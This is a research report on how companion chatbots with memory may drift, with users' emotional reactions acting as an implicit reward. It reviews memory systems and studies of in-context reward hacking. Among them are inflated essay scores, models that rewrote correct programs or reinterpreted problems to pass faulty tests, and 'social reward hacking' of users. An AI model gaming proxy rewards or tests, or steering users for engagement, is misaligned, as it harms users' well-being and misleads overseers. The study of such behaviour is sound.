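# User emotional reactions as an implicit reward signal in companion agents with memory

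## How a user's feelings can act as a reward

A companion agent is a chatbot that people build or use for an ongoing personal relationship with one user. The relationship may resemble a friendship, a romance, or having a confidant who is always available. A survey in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of US adults who use the internet make significant emotional or social use of AI.

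Many companion agents keep some memory of their user, and an agent with memory can change its behaviour without being retrained. If replies that drew strong feelings from the user are more likely to recur than replies that drew none, the user's feelings act as a reward, even though nobody chose them as one. Researchers have measured several parts of this process in separate settings, but no study has yet tested the whole process with real companion users, so how the parts fit together is still an inference.

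### Companion agents and what they remember

New York's business law includes memory in its definition of an "AI companion" (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2025). To qualify, a system must simulate a sustained human relationship, retain information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer service bots and tools that companies market mainly for productivity or research.

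Defining companion agents only by what they were designed for misses some of how people use them. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 people who already had AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, participants saw it much as they saw their own companions. This is why the definition here reads "build or use".

Memory means whatever the system keeps from earlier exchanges and shows to the model later. That can be the running conversation, saved notes, summaries, or old exchanges retrieved as examples. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) sorts agent memory by function. Factual memory holds knowledge about the user and the world, such as the name of the user's sister. Experiential memory holds what the agent did before and how it went. Working memory holds the material of the current task or conversation. Experiential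 memory matters most here, but the categories overlap. For example, the note "opens up when I sound worried" looks like a fact about the user but functions as advice to the agent.

Hu and colleagues also count a form of memory stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. This form needs separate treatment because changing a model's weights is different from changing what it reads. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) express the difference in symbols in *Reward Is Enough*. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, updates the weights θ after each round of experience. In the in-context version, θ stays fixed and only the text in front of the model grows. One frozen model can therefore behave differently with each of a million users, because each has a different memory.

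### The loop in symbols

At turn t the user sends a message, x_t. The model reads it together with the memory, M_t, and draws a reply, a_t, from a probability distribution over possible replies:

a_t ~ π(· | x_t, M_t)

The letter π, for "policy", stands for the model with its weights fixed. The user then reacts. The reaction, r_t, might be a long and tearful answer, a burst of anger, a word of thanks, or silence until the next day. The system updates the memory by some rule U, and the next turn begins with the result:

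M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, r_t)

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use nearly the same notation for agents that carry out tasks, and describe the cycle of acting, storing and reusing as a feedback loop. Their agents store task outcomes, whereas a companion stores a user's reactions. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a more general rule, in which feedback may change an agent's model, memory, tools or workflow, and the loop above is the case where only the memory changes.

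In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward and an algorithm adjusts the model to collect more of it. These two lines mention no such goal, but r_t can still work as a reward if a behaviour becomes more likely to recur when the user reacted strongly to it than when the user did not. The system may store a reply more readily if it drew a strong reaction. In *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, an emotional peak is enough to move a session into lasting memory. The system may also retrieve such a reply more readily, as does the robot in *Not Forgotten* (2026), whose memory favours emotionally intense events. Or the model may imitate the reply more readily because "thank you, I needed that" comes right after it in the transcript. Fixed-weight models can use blunter feedback than this, since Song and colleagues got them to raise a numerical score just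 by writing "Reward" in front of it.

All of this depends on memory influencing the agent's replies. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested that with three agents: one that queries hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that classifies attacks on a network. When a new request closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. What the agents stored also affected their accuracy. Using the same model, the hospital agent got 13% of its tasks right when it stored everything it did, and 39% when it stored only the results that matched the correct answer.

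Xiong and colleagues filtered for correctness, but a companion that filtered for emotion would, by the same mechanism, select for whatever arouses emotion. Work on hospital queries cannot show how strongly a model copies its own past style in intimate conversation.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that serve short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, over the user's long-term well-being. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can recognise and guard against a deliberate threat. The memory loop requires even less than their definition assumes, only a filter that favours strong reactions and a model that copies what passes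 the filter. The agent does not have to aim to provoke anyone, get better ratings or prolong conversations. Some designers build this kind of loop on purpose. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026), for example, couples an agent's past behaviour and its user's feedback to make the agent more coherent.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers. An agent has two styles, steady and dramatic. Its memory starts with nine steady replies and one dramatic reply. At each turn the agent picks a style in proportion to that style's share of memory, so the first reply has a 10% chance of being dramatic. The user reacts more strongly to drama, and the system stores 60% of dramatic replies but only 20% of steady ones and never deletes anything.

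Let D and S be the numbers of dramatic and steady replies in memory. The average-flow approximation ignores chance and lets both numbers grow at their average rates per turn:

dD/dt = 0.6 × D/(D + S)

dS/dt = 0.2 × S/(D + S)

Dividing the first line by the second gives dD/dS = 3D/S. Starting from D = 1 and S = 9, this gives D = (S/9)³, so the number of dramatic replies grows as the cube of the number of steady ones. The two numbers are equal when S² = 729, at which point there are 27 of each and 54 stored replies in all.

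The number of turns follows from the storage rates. Memory has gained 26 dramatic replies, which takes 26/0.6, or about 43, dramatic turns. It has gained 18 steady replies, which takes 18/0.2, or 90, steady turns. Half of memory is therefore dramatic after about 133 turns. The same steps give the rest of the path:

| Turns | Steady replies stored | Dramatic replies stored | Dramatic share of memory |
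|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 57 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| 133 | 27 | 27 | 50% |
| 583 | 54 | 216 | 80% |
| 1,573 | 81 | 729 | 90% |

The agent never compared the two styles or preferred one. Most of the first 133 replies were also steady, so a user rereading the conversation might not notice much.

Single runs vary widely around this average, mostly because of early luck. In about one run in eight, none of the first ten stored replies is dramatic, whereas the average flow has almost four dramatic ones by then. In one run in twenty, the first three are all dramatic, and the dramatic share has already passed 30%. Probabilists study such processes as urns, from which someone draws a ball and returns it with extra balls of the same colour. The example meets the conditions of a theorem on urns in *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023), so the dramatic share tends to 100% with probability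 one, even though the timing of its rise varies.

*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) discusses the same urn as a way to assign treatments in a clinical trial. Each success adds a ball for the treatment that worked, so the better treatment gradually takes over. This is a good property when success means a cure, but in the companion it means that the user felt something strongly.

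Two changes to the example show how much its result depends on its assumptions. First, suppose the system stores both styles at the same rate, so that the user's reaction makes no difference. The example then becomes George Pólya's classic urn model, in which, as Pemantle explains, the share settles at a random value. The dramatic share still averages 10% across many agents, but about one agent in thirteen ends up above 25% by chance. An auditor who sees a single companion grow more dramatic therefore cannot conclude that the user's feelings caused the change.

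Second, suppose the agent consults its memory only half the time and otherwise follows a trained habit of being dramatic in 10% of replies. Drama then levels off at about 37% of replies, well above where it began but still a minority. The assumption that an agent chooses in exact proportion to past reward is an old one in psychology, called the "law of effect". Pemantle describes the results of such learning models in animals and people as mixed, and there is no reason to expect language models to follow the law exactly. The user's reactions can also change, and a user who tires of the drama would bring the 60% down.

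### Where the loop can close

The loop can close within one conversation, in the stored memory of one user, or in retraining and ranking across all users.

Within one conversation, the memory is the transcript so far, so the model reads the user's reaction along with the next message without anyone having to save it. Behaviour does shift over long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far the assistant's persona shifted during long coding sessions in 23 models from 10 organisations. In 17 of them the shift was at least 0.30, on a scale where the largest was 1.00. Compacting the transcript, which replaces older text with something shorter, did not reliably reset the persona. The result shows that a persona can shift without any change to the weights, but since these were programming sessions, it does not show that users' feelings cause the shift.

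The effect can last months beyond the conversation in one user's stored memory, where the rule U matters much more. The effect may also be hard to undo. Wang and colleagues describe a process in which a faulty rule in memory influences an agent's actions, the record of those actions enters memory, and the agent later derives the same rule from that record. They found associations between older and newer rules that are consistent with this process but do not prove it. If companions behave the same way, deleting the note about sounding worried would not be enough, because the agent could write another from the worried conversations still in memory.

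In retraining and ranking, providers pool reactions from many users and adjust either the model's weights or the system that chooses among candidate outputs, to get more of the reactions that the providers count as good. The change also affects people who never gave feedback, including new users.

In this report, drift means a change in an agent's behaviour during deployment that comes from what it has stored or seen, with its weights unchanged. Only the loops through a conversation and through one user's memory produce it. Drift should disappear when someone removes the memory, while a change in the weights will still be there in a new account. If a provider trains its next model on conversations with companions that have drifted, a habit that began with one user could end up in the weights of the model everyone uses.

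### Drift and the personalisation a user wants

By this definition, drift is not bad in itself. A companion that learns to use a nickname, or to stop suggesting meditation to someone who hates it, has also changed through its memory, and people value such changes. A strong reaction doesn't show that something went wrong, either. A user may cry because the companion remembered the anniversary of a death, and be glad that it did.

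A companion's behavior can change because the user asked for the change or because the system adapted to the user's reactions. A user who says "be blunt with me" and gets blunt answers has chosen them. Suppose another user never asks for alarm, but writes three times as much whenever the companion sounds alarmed, and the companion becomes more alarmed over the spring. The system has treated that user's reaction as a request. The reaction is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is really wanted, and it does not always match what benefits the user. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how companions should use history, separates continuity that users welcome from the unwanted resurfacing of old matters, and it does not treat attachment or engagement as sufficient measures of a system's value.

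Another test is whether the user would keep the change after seeing it plainly. Kirk and colleagues propose something close to this when they call for systems that help users recognise relational dynamics they would not endorse on reflection. They explain that the test is difficult because what a person wants now may conflict with what serves them later, and a good companion might sometimes have to be less gratifying than the user would like. Worse, the relationship can alter the preferences the user brings to the test. Someone who has spent a year with an increasingly dramatic companion may sincerely say they like it that way. A user's approval therefore counts for more when it predates the change, or when the user has recently tried the alternative.

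## How companion memory systems store and use emotion

Emotion can influence a companion's memory when the system selects what to keep, when it selects what to show the model, and when it updates a record of the agent's own mood. Four systems from 2026 differ in how they use emotion at these points. None formally defines the user's reaction as a reward, but in each system that reaction can affect later replies.

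### ZifaMem: keeping the emotional peaks

ZifaMem has four layers of memory. A buffer holds the latest turns, and session summaries condense each conversation. Some summaries then become episodic memories, which are lasting records of particular events, and the top layer is a general model of the user. A session s moves from summary to episodic memory by this rule, where I_s is its importance score:

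promote(s) = 1 if I_s ≥ 0.5 or the session had an emotional peak, and 0 otherwise

The rule does not distinguish between joy, grief and anger at the agent.

When the user sends a new message, the system ranks the stored memories by a weighted sum:

score = 0.35 × (similarity + importance) + 0.30 × strength

Similarity measures how close the memory is in meaning to the new message. Strength depends on the memory's age, how often the system has accessed it, its importance and its emotional tags. Almost two thirds of the weight therefore goes to factors that don't depend on the new message. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user asks what to cook. A memory about cooking has a similarity of 0.8 and scores 0.4 on both strength and importance, for a total of 0.54. A memory of a family quarrel has a similarity of 0.3, but its strength is 0.9 and its importance 0.8, so it totals about 0.66 and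 ranks first.

Strong feelings influence the agent's later subject matter because they help decide which events it will read about. Nobody has shown that they also influence its style, for example that a model reading about a tearful session returns to the style of reply that came before the tears. Fang and colleagues could not have seen this in their five evaluations, which all used fixed dialogues or prewritten scenarios. No user could react to what the agent said, so the evaluations did not test for harmful adaptation.

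ZifaMem raised the average score across four models by 0.42, from a baseline of 3.70, on a test of emotional intelligence that another language model scored from 1 to 5. The baseline models read the entire raw history, so the gain came from organising the information rather than from having more of it. It is less clear whether the emotional tags caused the gain, since Fang and colleagues never ran the system without them. Adding a module that tracked the companion's mood produced no measurable gain. A more elaborate tracker of the user's emotions did no better than an average of the last three observations.

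Fang and colleagues also found that, with Gemini as the underlying model, ZifaMem lowered accuracy at telling fiction from reality by 10 percentage points. They warn that summaries can omit the cue that a statement was fictional. During role-play, a companion could therefore store a quarrel the user staged for a story as a real one.

### Auri: an agent with a mood of its own

Auri, the agent in *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling*, keeps a record of its own simulated emotions. Three numbers describe its energy, its valence (how pleasant the mood is) and its arousal (how excited it is). Auri also has twelve drives, such as curiosity and the wish to help others. It uses these to choose activities for its simulated life, such as studying or going to a concert. Each candidate activity b gets a score:

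S(b) = w × (match with bodily drives) + (1 − w) × (match with psychological and social drives)

The weight w equals 1 − σ(energy), where σ is the logistic function. It falls from 0.50 when Auri is exhausted (energy 0) to 0.27 when it is fully rested (energy 1), so Auri leans more towards rest when it is tired. A language model turns the chosen activity into a message, picture or diary entry in a tone that fits the current mood. The activity and the user's response then update the mood, with positive interactions raising valence. At the end of each day, the system adds a summary to memory, and a simulated night's rest restores energy and emotional balance.

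A warm response from the user can therefore make Auri's next messages more cheerful. But the system treats the warmth as a change in Auri's mood without linking it to the action that earned it, and the formula that selects activities does not include valence. The system also filters out recent activities, which discourages repetition. The user's reactions thus influence Auri's tone but have little direct effect on its choice of behaviour, although the model can still read in its memory how earlier conversations went.

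The designers tested Auri with 96 people aged 18 to 26. Of these, 42 compared it with a version that remembered facts but had no emotional model. On a five-point scale of how each version changed their feelings, where 3 means no change, the full version averaged 3.67 and the other averaged 3.24. In another part of the study, 15 people spent a week without the emotional module and then a week with it, and their average rose from 3.20 to 3.93. However, the average also rose from 3.17 to 3.83 among the 12 people who had the full system in both weeks, so most of the improvement may have come with time.

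Auri has more safeguards than the other systems here. It looks like a pet rather than a person, and a monitor checks for signs of extreme emotion or over-dependence and adds safety instructions to the prompt when it finds them. However, the study did not measure attachment or test whether Auri adapted in harmful ways. One participant said that seeing Auri "so unlucky" made their own life seem less bad. An agent that repeated whatever comforted this user would have more and more bad luck.

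### Interactive Memory Learning: a reward for remembering

Ke, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations*, do use an explicit reward, but a language model supplies it. Two small models manage the memory for a larger one, such as GPT-4o, which writes the replies and whose weights never change. The system works as follows:

1. The Planner reads each turn and decides whether to save it. A language model acting as judge rates the turn's long-term value from 0 to 1, which gives an immediate reward, r_proxy. Discarding a valuable turn brings a penalty.
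2. When a later message arrives, the Trigger picks one stored memory or none, and the larger model writes a reply with it.
3. The judge rates the reply for relevance, tone and use of memory, which gives r_qual.
4. If the reply used a memory, the system goes back to the Planner's decision to save it and increases the reward for that decision.

The Planner's final reward for saving a memory is

r_truth = r_proxy + λ × r_qual × (1 if the Trigger used the memory, otherwise 0)

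with λ = 0.5 in the main experiments. The judge's instructions list "significant emotional moments" as high in value, alongside facts, preferences and plans. Suppose the judge gives a tearful confession 0.8 and a dull fact 0.2. If the agent never uses the confession, saving it still earns 0.8. If the dull fact later supports a reply rated 0.9, saving it earns 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. The Planner gets more for the confession that nobody needed than for the fact that proved useful.

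After each session, the system adjusts the two small models with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method. For each decision, ρ is its probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The advantage, A, is how much better the outcome was than the system had predicted. Training raises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

plus a bonus for keeping decisions varied. Decisions that turned out better than expected become more likely. The clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to change any decision's probability by more than about 20% in one update.

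This is a complete feedback loop, but the feedback is the judge's score, and the user's reaction enters only as text to remember. In one example, a vegetarian user turns down a cold salad, the Planner saves a preference for hot and spicy food, and the agent later suggests spicy tofu. A provider would only need to replace the judge's score with a measure of the user's reaction, such as the length of the next message, to close the loop described in the opening section. The measure could probably be crude, because the system still worked, with somewhat lower scores, when Ke and colleagues used judges with only about a billion parameters.

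The design also makes drift harder to distinguish from retraining. The model that writes the replies stays fixed, but the Planner and Trigger learn by updating their weights, so deleting the user's memories would not remove any preference the Planner had learned for certain kinds of memory.

Ke and colleagues tested the system on 50 conversations from each of three existing datasets. Five evaluators preferred its replies to those of the strongest rival in 66% of comparisons. Over five sessions, the share of valuable memories that the Planner failed to save fell from 48% to 3%. Learning during use added less to reply quality. Switching it off lowered scores on a 100-point measure of similarity to human text by 0.5, 4.2 and 0.7 points on the three datasets. The conversations already existed, so nobody in them was reacting to the agent, and the study did not test for harmful adaptation.

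### PAIR: reactions from real users

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) came closer to the full feedback loop. They tested their companion, PAIR, with 19 people over 14 days and 1,093 sessions. In each session the user described an event, rated their feelings, had a short guided conversation and rated their feelings again. Every evening a model summarized the day in at most 150 words, covering recurring concerns, the user's corrections and how earlier advice had turned out. Later prompts included this summary, so a reaction to Monday's advice could change Tuesday's advice without retraining.

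After one participant complained that PAIR exaggerated her feelings, she noticed that it began to use calmer language. Six participants said that the system acted on their feedback, but nine described corrections that did not last or said that they had stopped making them.

Users' average rating of PAIR's helpfulness rose from 4.94 to 5.14 out of 7 between the first week and the second. The advice may have improved, users may have learned how to talk to PAIR, or PAIR may have been learning to please them. One participant said its responses were "validating what I really wanted to hear", and later questioned the behaviour that those responses had affirmed. Quan and colleagues did not test whether PAIR's advice became more flattering over the two weeks, and we can't tell from the higher ratings alone. They recommend following up on what happens after the advice as well as on the immediate emotional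 response.

### When users want a companion to remember

People who use companions often want them to remember more. *Before Bringing It Up*, an October 2026 study, draws on interviews with 14 users in two rounds. Its findings on memory come from the second round, in which eight people described times when a companion remembered, forgot or brought up something about them. A sample this small can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how common they are.

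One participant liked it when the companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried, because the companion referred to a shared activity without saying that it remembered. Another described a role-play character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a familiar gesture. Participants were also frustrated when a companion ignored things they had deliberately told it.

Much of the unwanted recall involved emotions. One companion asked a participant if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another companion abandoned a life-or-death scene in a role-play to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. A third participant preferred that a companion not keep temporary moods at all, and said one week was enough if it had to. Memory that prioritizes emotional peaks is likely to keep this sort of material. It might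 also keep the user's annoyance at the reminder, since annoyance can be a peak.

One participant asked the companion to check with her before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored. The researchers used the interviews to write a prompt called Reconsider. Before replying, the model checks whether a memory is still true, whether the user permits its use, whether it would help, whether this is the right moment, and how much it supports. The model then ignores the memory, uses it silently, mentions it, or asks the user before using it.

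Two language models judged 400 pairs of replies and preferred Reconsider to a short baseline prompt by 15 and 23 percentage points (wins minus losses). In a smaller comparison, the full prompt led a version that lacked only the memory rules by about 6 and 8 points. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from the prompt's general conversational advice. Neither comparison included judgments from companion users.

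### Knowing the cause of distress is not enough

One argument for emotional memory is that a companion will support someone better if it knows why they are upset. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,000 simulated people, each followed over two to three simulated years. In the emotional support test, a simulated user has private thoughts that the companion cannot see. A language model that can see these thoughts rates the companion's support from 0 to 5.

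Every condition in the comparison below uses GPT-5-mini. In one, the model had the dialogue history but no external memory system. In the others, one of seven memory or retrieval systems gave it the eight records that seemed most relevant.

| What the judge rated | Full history | Seven memory and retrieval systems |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the cause of distress | 0.85 | 0.97 to 1.08 |
| Empathy | 2.00 | 1.56 to 1.85 |
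| Helping the user manage the emotion | 1.52 | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| Fitting support to the person | 1.78 | 1.62 to 1.86 |
| Respecting the user's choices | 2.02 | 1.97 to 2.26 |
| Building a basis for further conversation | 2.02 | 1.98 to 2.26 |

All seven systems got better at identifying the cause but worse at empathy and at helping the user manage the emotion. Wu and colleagues suggest that retrieval breaks a coherent history into fragments, and that the model has not learned when to rely on these fragments or how to use them. All the scores are low, including those for the full history. Both the users and the judge were language models.

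These results seem to conflict with the gains from ZifaMem. Both studies tested Mem0, an existing memory system. In Fang and colleagues' test, it raised Claude's emotional intelligence score from 3.63 with raw history to 4.46, but in LifeSide it lowered GPT-5-mini's empathy score by 8% and its score for helping with emotions by 38%. The studies used different models and judges, which may explain the difference. Fang and colleagues also scored a single reply to a replayed conversation, where mentioning the right piece of history can raise the score a lot, while LifeSide scored support over several turns. A companion that remembers the user's exam failure may therefore seem more caring in one reply but be no better at calming the user down.

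## An experiment on in-context reward hacking in essay editing

A memory system can show a model a user's past reactions, but this has an effect only if the model responds to them. The clearest tests of this use a score in place of the user's reaction. They show that a model with fixed weights can raise a score it reads in its prompt, although researchers disagree about how much the score itself contributes to the increase.

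In-context reward hacking happens when a model uses information in its prompt to raise a proxy score at the expense of the real goal, without any change to its weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) measured it in essay editing, where a model judge's scores rose while human readers saw little improvement or even a decline. They did not coin the term, which also appears in the title of concurrent work by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues.

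### Raising a score without retraining

The method of Song and colleagues gives a model the same task many times:

1. The system builds a prompt from the task, the model's earlier attempts, the score of each attempt and an instruction.
2. The model writes a new attempt.
3. A rule, a separate model or the same model with a different prompt scores the attempt.
4. The system saves the attempt with its score and starts again.

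The instruction is either to produce something completely different from every earlier attempt or to produce something that will earn a higher reward. In one version the system alternates between the two, and in another the model chooses.

One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 4, 6 and 8, for example, (6 − 4) × (4 + 8) works. GPT-4.1 had 50 tries at each of 100 problems. A second copy of GPT-4.1 gave it feedback by rating each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24, but nobody told it whether an answer was correct.

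With alternating instructions, the model solved 90% of the problems in at least one of its 50 tries. Independent attempts solved only 49%, even though the researchers used the true answers to pick the best one. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model criticises its own work in words, reached 47% and 44%. The ratings were only a proxy for correctness, but in this case both rose together.

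The method also did well in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory that the model operates by typing commands. GPT-4.1 mini's best scores averaged 88 out of 100, against 83 for Self-Refine. The test that best separates learning from lucky guessing used scientific papers published after the model's training. The model saw only a paper's title and had to guess its abstract, scoring the share of the real abstract's wording that it recovered. After 200 rounds it recovered 59%, while the best of 1,024 independent guesses recovered 44%.

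When Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, performance dropped. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had found something similar with simpler feedback in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. Their models sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories and were told only whether each guess was right. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 6% to 72% accuracy. Removing or reversing the feedback eliminated nearly all of the gain. The models learned poorly from their mistakes, and the most successful methods kept only the correct guesses in the prompt.

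### Is it the reward or the repetition?

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, dispute that models learn from the reward itself. They reversed the rewards so that the best attempts had the lowest scores, replaced the rewards with random numbers, or deleted them. Qwen-3.5-9B improved about as much on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld as it had with the true rewards. They then gave six models a fixed set of past attempts and changed only the scores beside them. True rewards helped and also beat both random and reversed rewards in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem.

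Seeing the old attempts had a larger effect. Without any memory, 16% of the model's new programs happened to match one of ten earlier attempts. With those attempts in the prompt but no scores, 34% did. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered this only to about 27%, and telling the model to try something different left it near 30%. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3% to 13%. The extra repetition disappeared when a written summary replaced the attempts.

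These results may be compatible with those of Monea and colleagues, whose best methods used feedback to decide which answers to keep, whereas Kwon and colleagues kept both good and bad attempts. A reward could therefore matter a lot when it is used to select what the model sees, but very little when it is only shown as a number beside each attempt. The conflict with Song and colleagues' results is harder to resolve. The two teams used different models and different amounts of history. Kwon and colleagues showed at most ten past attempts at a time, while Song and colleagues showed as many as would fit and found that cutting the history to three hurt performance. Kwon and colleagues also did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters.

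If the same pattern holds in conversation, a companion's storage rule matters more than whether the model understands the user's feelings, and the model could repeat stored replies even if they had hurt the user. Saving short summaries, as PAIR does, might lead to less copying than saving exchanges word for word. But these are guesses based on computer programs, where exact repeats are easy to count, and a companion's style is much harder to measure.

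### Emotion does not come with a label

Song and colleagues labelled each number "Reward" and usually told the model to get a higher one. Monea and colleagues told the model in words whether each guess was correct. A user who writes "I can't stop crying" gives neither a score nor an instruction to raise it, and could be crying because the last reply was comforting or because it was cruel. So these experiments show what a model can do with labelled feedback, but not whether it would treat a user's emotion the same way.

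A developer could add the missing label. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) includes prompts for scoring a user's reaction to an assistant as 100, 80, 20 or 0. The first step in one prompt is to check whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort count as unclear. Much of what people say to a companion would probably fail this test, because people rarely judge a confidant's last remark.

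Users' reactions are also an unreliable guide to quality. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback in two collections of real chats. Using the content of that feedback improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses simulated users' next messages to train a model's weights. It describes these messages as noisy evidence about the agent's earlier actions.

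### Five rounds of essay editing

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as judge and another as writer. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and the judge read the new version, for five rounds. Both copies had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. The researchers ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4.

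They also varied how much history each copy could see. The writer and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds, which gave four settings and 92 series of essays per model.

To find out whether the essays had improved, the researchers hired 23 people with humanities degrees or jobs teaching the humanities. Three of them graded each essay with the same rubric. No one graded two versions from the same series, so a grader could not reward an essay for having changed. A third copy of the model, the "offline" judge, also graded each essay without seeing its history and had no influence on the editing.

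With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then rated the edited versions much higher than the humans did, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or declined towards the end.

In one published series, a student's essay about leading a school choral speaking team opened with a description of wind and heavy rain. After two rounds of editing, the wind "howled relentlessly", the rain was "torrential", and a new ending stated the lesson about leadership. The judge's score for detail had risen from 5 to 9. In the next round, the writer returned the same text, and the judge lowered the score to 7.

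The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. If the writer had found wording that GPT-3.5 generally overrates, the offline judge, also GPT-3.5, would have overrated the essays too. Most of the inflation must therefore have come from earlier text in the editing judge's context, such as its own advice and the writer's attempts to follow it.

The comparison of the four settings also points to the history:

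| Previous rounds the writer saw | Previous rounds the judge saw | Gap between GPT-3.5's scores and human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

The total amount of history cannot explain this pattern, because the gap was clear when both copies saw one round and not significant when one saw three. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads writer and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. But the evidence is thin, because each setting had only 23 series and a real gap could have gone undetected in the last two rows.

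GPT-4's scores were also too high, but they were closer to the human scores, which rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues took this as a hint that stronger models might be less prone to the problem. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found the opposite on tasks with deliberate loopholes, which more capable models exploited more often after reflecting on their low scores. Both studies used models that are now old, so neither trend can be assumed to hold for current ones.

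### Does a companionship have the same shared history?

The user of a companion agent is in some ways like the editing judge. The user and the companion have been through the same conversation, and the user reads each new reply in light of it. A pet name that means nothing to a stranger can make the user happy because the user remembers how it began. The user's reaction therefore depends on the history as well as the reply, as the judge's scores did. Reactions could grow warmer over the months even if the replies did no more good than before.

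But the writer and the judge were copies of the same model, so they were likely to make similar mistakes. Pan and colleagues never paired a writer with a different kind of judge, so they could not tell how much of the gap depended on that similarity. A human user has different blind spots and can notice a companion's habit and get tired of it. The judge also gave scores and written advice in every round, while many users never say what they want the companion to change.

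The user and the companion also share only part of their history. The user remembers work, friends and last night's argument, much of which never enters the chat, while the companion may see only the latest messages and a few stored notes. If the essay results carried over, this mismatch would make the gap smaller, but a comparison of one and three rounds of editing provides little evidence about a year of conversation.

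Companion agents also have no obvious equivalent of the 23 human graders. Pan and colleagues could treat the graders' essay scores as the truth because everyone used the same rubric. An outsider who reads one reply from a companion may miss why it mattered. *Online vs Offline* (2024) found that outside raters' judgments of empathetic chatbots did not reflect the experience of the people who had chatted with them, and that the raters agreed little with one another. It recommends relying on the users themselves. Users know best how a conversation felt, but their relationship with the companion may have changed their standards.

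The essay experiment applies most directly to a companion that uses one model both to write replies and to rate them from the same transcript. A provider could make the rater more independent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge approved 72% of wrong answers, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before rating someone else's. This works when a question has a correct answer, but it is harder to see what a rater should commit to before deciding whether a reply comforted someone.

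### Newer models and faulty feedback

In *COBALT* (February 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested how newer models respond when the feedback is wrong. They took 184 programming problems, each with a few visible tests that give an input and the expected output. In every problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests, which made both tests wrong. A model wrote a program, saw one test that the program had failed, and could then revise it, for eight rounds in all. Hidden, correct tests measured whether the program worked.

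A correct program fails exactly the two faulty tests, so a model that starts with the right answer sees only bad feedback. It does best by trusting the problem statement and leaving the program alone. Often the models did not:

| Model | Correct at first | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
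| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5 often broke its program to satisfy a faulty test, then repaired it when a correct test failed in the next round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often built new errors on old ones, although it had kept improving from round to round on the same kind of problem when the tests were correct.

The models often reinterpreted the problem and rarely just wrote the wrong answer into the program. In one problem, a shopper can steal items while the checkout assistant is busy, and the program must find the least the shopper can pay. If the assistant needs no time for any item, the shopper has to pay for everything. The model's first program correctly gave 111 for such a case, but the faulty test required 0. The model then rewrote the program so that the shopper could leave without going through the checkout. For most of the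 models, such reinterpretations made up 40% to 70% of the cases that Chen and colleagues identified as hacking.

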